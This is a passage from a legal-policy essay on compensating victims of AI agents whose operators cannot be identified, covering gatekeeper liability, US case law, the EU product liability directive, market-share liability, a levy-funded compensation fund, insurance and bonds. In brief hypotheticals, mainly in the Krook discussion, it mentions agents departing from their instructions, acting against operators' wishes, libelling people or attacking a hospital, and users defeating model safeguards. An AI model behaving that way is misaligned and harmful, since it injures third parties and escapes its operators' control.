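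A gatekeeper is someone who can prevent misconduct by refusing to help with it, as an accountant can refuse to approve false accounts. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should charge such people for misconduct that others commit and mainly profit from. He proposed four conditions:

- The law can't deter the wrongdoers themselves.
- Gatekeepers don't already have enough reason to step in.
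- They can stop the misconduct reliably, whatever other options the wrongdoers have.
- The law can get them to do so at a reasonable cost.

The law rarely deters anonymous operators, and a model vendor gains little from helping a stranger sue one of its customers. But vendors can't reliably stop misconduct, because operators can switch to another vendor or an open-weight model. Requiring vendors to review everything that agents publish would be very expensive, while keeping a verified name on file costs a few dollars.

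Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner applied similar reasoning to the internet in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2006). They argued that providers should bear some liability for malicious software that their subscribers spread, because the culprits are often out of the law's reach and providers can detect and disconnect them. They added that liability would make the price of internet service reflect the harm it enables. They also recognised the risk of over-blocking, where providers turn away harmless customers to protect themselves.

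Suppose an account earns a vendor $50 a year in profit. Its owner uses the agent to fix free software. This work is worth $80 a year to the owner beyond the price, and $400 a year in total to the software's users. Each year there is a 0.05% chance that the agent will cause $200,000 of harm, so full liability would cost the vendor an average of $100 a year. If the vendor raises its price by $100, the owner leaves. Society then loses $530 of benefits to avoid $100 of expected harm, because the software's users don't pay the vendor for their benefit.

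A rule can avoid much of this loss by making the vendor pay only when the vendor can't identify the operator. A vendor that has an operator's verified name on file then has no reason to drop that operator, however unusual the agent's work. Vendors would still turn away people who can't pass an identity check.

### Why knowledge isn't enough

American courts rarely hold a company liable merely because its customers misuse an ordinary service. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul sued social media companies for aiding the group by letting it use their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that liability for aiding requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, and that failing to remove the group's accounts did not meet that standard.

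*Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, a legal commentary on the case, suggests that courts might treat banks differently because banks know more about their customers than platforms know about their users. A model vendor that has checked a customer's passport and logged every request looks more like a bank than a platform. If courts adopted that distinction without requiring vendors to check who their customers are, vendors would have a reason to collect less information about them.

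The US Supreme Court took a narrower view of copyright in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Over about two years, record companies' investigators sent Cox, an internet provider, 163,148 notices of piracy on its subscribers' connections, and Cox disconnected only 32 subscribers for it. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court reversed on 25 March 2026. Seven justices held that a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it, so knowing about the piracy and doing too little is not enough. According to Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (2026), the ruling will probably affect a similar suit that seeks up to $2.6 billion from Verizon.

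The case also illustrates over-blocking. Disconnecting one pirate could have cut off everyone in a household, a coffee shop or a student dormitory.

Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win, but for a different reason. In their view, a company can also be liable for knowingly helping with a specific wrong. Sotomayor gave the example of a person who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot someone with it. She warned that the majority's rule would let a provider sell a connection, without risking liability, to a customer who admitted that another company had cut them off for years of piracy. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, also criticise the majority, saying that it distorted the ordinary meaning of "intent".

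*Cox* doesn't govern cases about defamation or break-ins, which follow other rules. A victim's best argument in those cases would resemble Sotomayor's example. If a host receives proof that an agent on one of its machines is attacking a hospital and keeps renting out the machine, the hospital could argue that the host chose to help. But this argument covers only the damage done after the warning, and an agent can do most of its damage before anyone sends one.

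*Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* explains that the law generally doesn't hold people liable for failing to act unless they had a duty to act. A legislature could create such a duty by requiring vendors and hosts to keep their customers identifiable.

### The companies a victim might sue

A victim can argue that a **model vendor** was itself careless, for example by letting an unverified account run an agent around the clock and ignoring warning signs. Under AB 316, the vendor can still raise its usual defences, such as arguing that it owed the victim no duty.

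Vendors have other defences in defamation cases. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim over a false ChatGPT answer that accused him of embezzlement, partly because OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT makes mistakes and the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. A stranger who reads an agent's blog sees no such warning, so a victim like Scott Shambaugh would have a somewhat better case.

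The **developer of an open-weight model** has no contact with the operator and can't recall downloaded copies. A victim could argue that releasing the model was careless, but would have to show that the release made a difference when similar models were available. Several of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which may have no assets within the court's reach.

The **developer of an agent framework**, the software that gives a model its tools and schedule, could build in an identifier or an automatic shut-off. But OpenClaw and similar programs are open source, so an operator can delete either feature. The volunteers who write such programs may also have little money. A licence that disclaims liability does not bind a victim who never accepted it.

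A **host** usually knows less than a vendor about what an agent is doing, so it is less able to foresee harm. Axios asks who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model in the cloud and the agent harms another company. Anat Lior told the outlet that the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that hosts and deployers may deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm. When the model is open-weight and the operator is unknown, the host may be the only remaining company with money and a local address.

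A **platform** has the clearest protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act forbids treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. GitHub therefore isn't liable for a libelous page it hosts, even if it knows the page is false. In *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), a federal appeals court also used Section 230 to reject a complaint that the site hadn't verified users' ages, so a complaint that a platform never checked who opened an account could fail for the same reason.

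Section 230 probably protects a model vendor less, because the vendor's model helped to create the text. The Supreme Court could have clarified the law in *Gonzalez v. Google*, decided alongside *Taamneh*, but it didn't reach the question. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report, which limits the harm but doesn't compensate the victim.

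### Strict liability for developers

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat developing and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Victims could then recover damages from developers without proving carelessness, as long as the harm resulted from the risks that make the activity dangerous. Weil would also allow punitive damages when a smaller accident revealed a risk of a catastrophe too large for anyone to compensate, and would require developers to carry insurance.

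This approach is attractive for the victim of an anonymous operator because nobody needs to know what the operator told the agent or how closely they watched it. But Weil's argument is based on the danger of systems that their makers can't predict or control. It applies better to an agent that acted against its operator's wishes than to one that obeyed a criminal, and a court may be unable to tell which happened if the operator is never found.

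In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) examines this problem in criminal law, mainly the UK's. In one scenario, an agent commits a crime for a user who has hidden behind a VPN, a shell company or an open model that needs no account. The agent may have departed from its instructions, or the user may have ordered the crime or defeated the model's safeguards. Without the logs, a prosecutor can't show which of these happened, so Krook rates the developer's liability as "unlikely".

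The only identifiable people may be workers whom the agent hired online to run errands. Krook warns that police will be tempted to pursue them, though someone who bought supplies without knowing about the plan would normally be innocent. The agent's messages to these workers could still be useful evidence. If the agent told a worker that it had decided to do something other than what its human asked, that message would serve as the proof that the logs would have provided.

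A developer might argue that a user who defeated its safeguards caused the harm. Krook says the developer should then have to prove who the user was, that the user did defeat the safeguards, and possibly that the safeguards were good enough. A developer that can't name the user would lose this defence. If this rule were applied to civil claims, it would give developers a reason to know their customers without making them pay for every harm.

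Strict liability has several disadvantages. The developer of a free model can't raise its price to cover the damages and might stop releasing models, which would hurt everyone who uses them safely. One large judgment might bankrupt a small developer. American courts would also have to depart from tradition. Gervais and Nay explain that these courts have usually treated software as information or a service, which largely excludes strict product liability. Recently, though, some courts have begun to analyse AI systems as products.

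### The EU's identify-or-pay rule

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product, so its manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if the manufacturer took care. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can instead sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, or, if there is neither, the company that handles its deliveries.

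Under Article 8, if no responsible company in the EU is known, the victim can ask a distributor, such as a shop, to name one or to name the distributor that supplied it with the product. A distributor that can't do so within one month becomes liable itself. The same rule applies to an online marketplace that presents the product in a way that makes an average consumer think the marketplace or a trader under its control is selling it. The EU's 1985 directive had a similar rule for suppliers but set no fixed deadline.

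The new directive applies to products that companies first supply or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states must have laws implementing it in place by 9 December. The 1985 directive still covers older products, but an older product counts as new if a software update substantially changes it. Austria's government hadn't sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

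Only natural persons can claim, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. The table shows how it would apply if a defect in an agent caused the harm.

| What the agent does | Whether the directive covers it |
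|---|---|
| Gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug | Yes |
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, unless the family can restore them for free |
| Deletes a self-employed designer's client files | No, because the designer uses the data for work |
| Breaks into a company's network | No, because a company isn't a natural person |
| Empties someone's savings account | No, because the loss is purely financial |
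| Publishes a libel | No, unless it causes a medically recognised psychological injury |

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explains these exclusions. The directive exists to protect people's health and property, so financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination don't create liability by themselves. It excludes all data used for work to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits. The preamble also says that information isn't a product, which makes a claim over a false article even harder. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

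Victims whose losses aren't covered must rely on national law, which usually requires them to prove fault. The EU planned to make that easier with an AI Liability Directive, but withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

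The identify-or-pay rule also does not reveal who ran the agent, only which company made or supplied it. If the maker is already known, the distributor has nothing to add. The directive does not cover free software developed and shared outside any business, so the volunteers behind a program like OpenClaw would usually be exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

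When the directive does apply, it solves two problems that an unknown operator creates elsewhere. The manufacturer can't reduce its payment by blaming a third party, so the victim is still compensated for the operator's share of the fault. In California, the victim might lose some of that compensation. The directive also gives the victim three years to sue from the time they know, or should know, about the harm, the defect and the company responsible, so they don't run out of time while still looking for the company. However, the claim normally expires ten years after the product went on sale.

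The victim still has to prove a defect. An agent that carries out a criminal's instructions isn't necessarily defective, but courts must consider misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. If the technology makes a defect too difficult to prove, the victim need only show that one is likely, and the manufacturer must then disprove it.

### A version for model vendors

Lawmakers could adapt the idea to help identify operators. A victim would first have to persuade a court that the harm probably came from a customer's account with a vendor, and that the claim was strong enough to justify identifying the customer. The vendor would then have one month to give the court the customer's verified name. If it failed, it would have to pay the victim's loss up to a fixed limit.

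A vendor could avoid paying by naming the next company in the chain, as distributors can in Europe. If the account belonged to a router or reseller, that company would also have a month to name its customer, and whichever company couldn't do so would pay. Resellers that let customers stay anonymous would have to charge enough to cover the harm.

The month would have to start with the court's order rather than the victim's letter. Otherwise vendors would name customers to anyone who complained, because refusing could cost them a lot of money. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a vendor must still pay when the name it gives turns out to be false. A vendor that could avoid paying by producing any name would accept poor documents, but one that had to pay whenever a customer had used a borrowed passport would turn away more honest people.

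The earlier example of a vendor with a million customers suggests how vendors would respond. The riskiest 50,000 customers included 150 of the 500 harmful operators, and a $3 check revealed 80% of true names. Suppose each harmful operator causes $5,000 of harm and victims can trace every case to the right account. Checking a high-risk customer would save the vendor $12 on average, four times the cost of the check. Checking any other customer would save only about $1.47. The vendor would therefore check only the riskiest customers and pay for harm caused by the rest. If the average harm were $50,000, the vendor would save money by checking everyone.

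Victims can't trace every case, which weakens the incentive. Vendors might delete their logs sooner to prevent a match, so the rule would have to set a minimum period for keeping them. The rule would do nothing about self-hosted agents.

### Dividing the bill by market share

A victim who can't find out which vendor's model wrote a libel might try to sue all the vendors. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) offers a precedent. Judith Sindell said that a drug called DES, which her mother had taken during pregnancy, had given her cancer. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't find out which one had made the pills her mother took. The California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay a part of the damages that matched its market share, unless it proved that it couldn't have made those pills.

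The comparison with AI agents is weak. All the companies sold essentially the same drug, so market share was a fair estimate of each one's contribution to the harm. AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards, so a vendor with many cautious business customers could have a large share of sales but a small share of the abuse. Nobody knows the market share of a model that people download and copy freely. The plaintiff in *Sindell* could not identify which manufacturer had caused her injury, whereas someone harmed by an anonymous operator's AI agent cannot identify the operator, and the vendor may have done nothing wrong.

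Letting defendants prove that they didn't cause the harm, as the ruling did, could still be useful. A DES manufacturer escaped Sindell's suit by proving that it hadn't made the drug until after she was born. Similarly, a vendor with complete logs could search them for the libel and show that its model hadn't written it. Vendors without logs would have to pay, which would give them a reason to keep some. But this would also pressure vendors to store and search private conversations, and a court would have to trust the defendant's own search.

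### A fund for untraced operators

British motor insurers have long compensated the victims of drivers whom nobody can identify. They set up the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) in 1946, and every company that sells motor insurance in the UK must belong to it and contribute. Someone injured by an untraced driver applies directly to the bureau, which investigates the accident and calculates compensation much as a court would. An applicant who disagrees can go to an arbitrator. Bianca Cameron could still apply to this fund after she lost her case against an unknown driver.

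The MIB estimates that an uninsured or hit-and-run driver injures somebody about every 20 minutes, or roughly 26,000 people a year. Its levy on insurers is several hundred million pounds a year, and insurers pass this cost on to their customers. A levy of £400 million would be about £10 for each of the roughly 40 million licensed vehicles.

A fund to compensate victims of AI agents could collect a levy from model vendors. Suppose untraced operators cause 10,000 harms a year, averaging $5,000 each, and vendors have 20 million paid accounts. A levy of $2.50 per account per year would cover the $50 million total. Nobody has measured the number of harms, but if it were ten times as high, the levy would still be only $25.

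If the fund received one invalid claim for every valid one and spent $1,000 investigating each, it would need another $20 million, or $1 per account. Fraud is a serious risk, because a person could run an agent that insulted them and then claim compensation. The MIB has a similar problem with damaged cars, and normally pays for property damage by an unidentified vehicle only when someone has also suffered a significant injury. An AI fund could require evidence of a real loss and pay modest fixed amounts for defamation, since damage to a reputation is hard to measure.

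The levy would also be somewhat unfair. If self-hosted agents caused 30% of the harm, $0.75 of the $2.50 that vendors' customers pay would cover harm from agents unconnected to any vendor. Charging hosts and sellers of powerful computers would spread the cost, but a levy on every computer that can run a model would mostly fall on people who never run an agent.

The EU directive allows member states to use such funds, preferably without public money, to compensate victims of defective products when nobody is held liable or the liable company is insolvent. The provision doesn't cover defamation or a business's losses, but a national legislature could create a broader fund.

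### Insurance and bonds

British drivers must have insurance, which gives the MIB a large group of policyholders to charge. Lawmakers could similarly require operators to insure their agents. This would help victims of operators who can't afford to pay, but an operator who hides from the law can also ignore the requirement. To enforce it, vendors or hosts would have to ask for proof of insurance before letting an agent run. Nobody could check a self-hosted agent unless the sites it visited demanded the same proof.

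Insurers, however, are moving to limit their cover for AI. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. One removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", the part of a business policy that normally includes libel. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion for claims involving almost any use of AI. An identified operator may therefore be uninsured for the harm, and a small host that became liable for a stranger's agent might have to pay from its own funds. A few specialist companies have begun to sell cover for AI failures, mostly to businesses.

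Victims can also insure themselves. Many American drivers have coverage that pays when an unidentified driver hits them, and a company's cyber insurance can cover losses from a break-in even if no one identifies the intruder. Insurance is probably the quickest way for a business to recover its losses, but potential victims have to pay for it. Individuals can rarely buy insurance against being defamed.

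A bond would put more of the cost on operators. California requires licensed building contractors to have a $25,000 bond, under which a surety company pays certain customers whom the contractor has wronged and then seeks the money from the contractor. A website could require a similar bond for agents that run unattended. The agent would show a bond number, and a victim could claim from the surety without learning the operator's name. At a premium of 2%, a $25,000 bond would cost the operator $500 a year, which is reasonable for an agent that handles payments but too much for most hobbyists. The bond would also cover only an eighth of a $200,000 loss.

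A bond would also help with abandoned agents. Once the operator stops paying the premium, the surety cancels the bond, and the sites that require one shut the agent out.

### What a fund does to deterrence

A fund compensates victims but doesn't by itself make operators more careful. In the earlier hypothetical, an operator who might cause $200,000 of harm expected to pay $12,000, which was too little to justify a $30,000 precaution. A $2.50 levy doesn't change that, because careful and careless operators pay the same amount.

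A fund could even reduce what operators expect to pay, because victims who can get money from it have less reason to look for the operator. If the chance of identification fell from 20% to 5% as a result, the operator's expected payment would fall from $12,000 to $3,000. To prevent this, the fund should take over the victim's claim after paying it and try to recover the money from the operator.

A fund could pursue some operators whom no individual would sue. A victim who has lost $5,000 won't spend $24,000 on a search, but a fund might find that the same agent had harmed 100 people, for a total of $500,000. At the 6% chance of recovery in the earlier example, their combined claim is worth $30,000, which is more than the search costs. The fund could also compare the times, accounts and network addresses in many victims' reports.

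Lawmakers could also base each vendor's levy on how many untraced harms its customers cause. Suppose two vendors have 10 million accounts each, and one vendor's customers cause 2,000 of the 10,000 untraced harms while the other's cause 8,000. A flat levy charges both vendors $2.50 per account. A levy based on their records would charge the first $1 and the second $4, so the second could save up to $30 million a year by matching the first. But the fund can only set these rates if it knows which vendor's model each agent used. A vendor whose models are hard to trace would look safer than it was, unless the fund charged more to vendors that kept no searchable logs.
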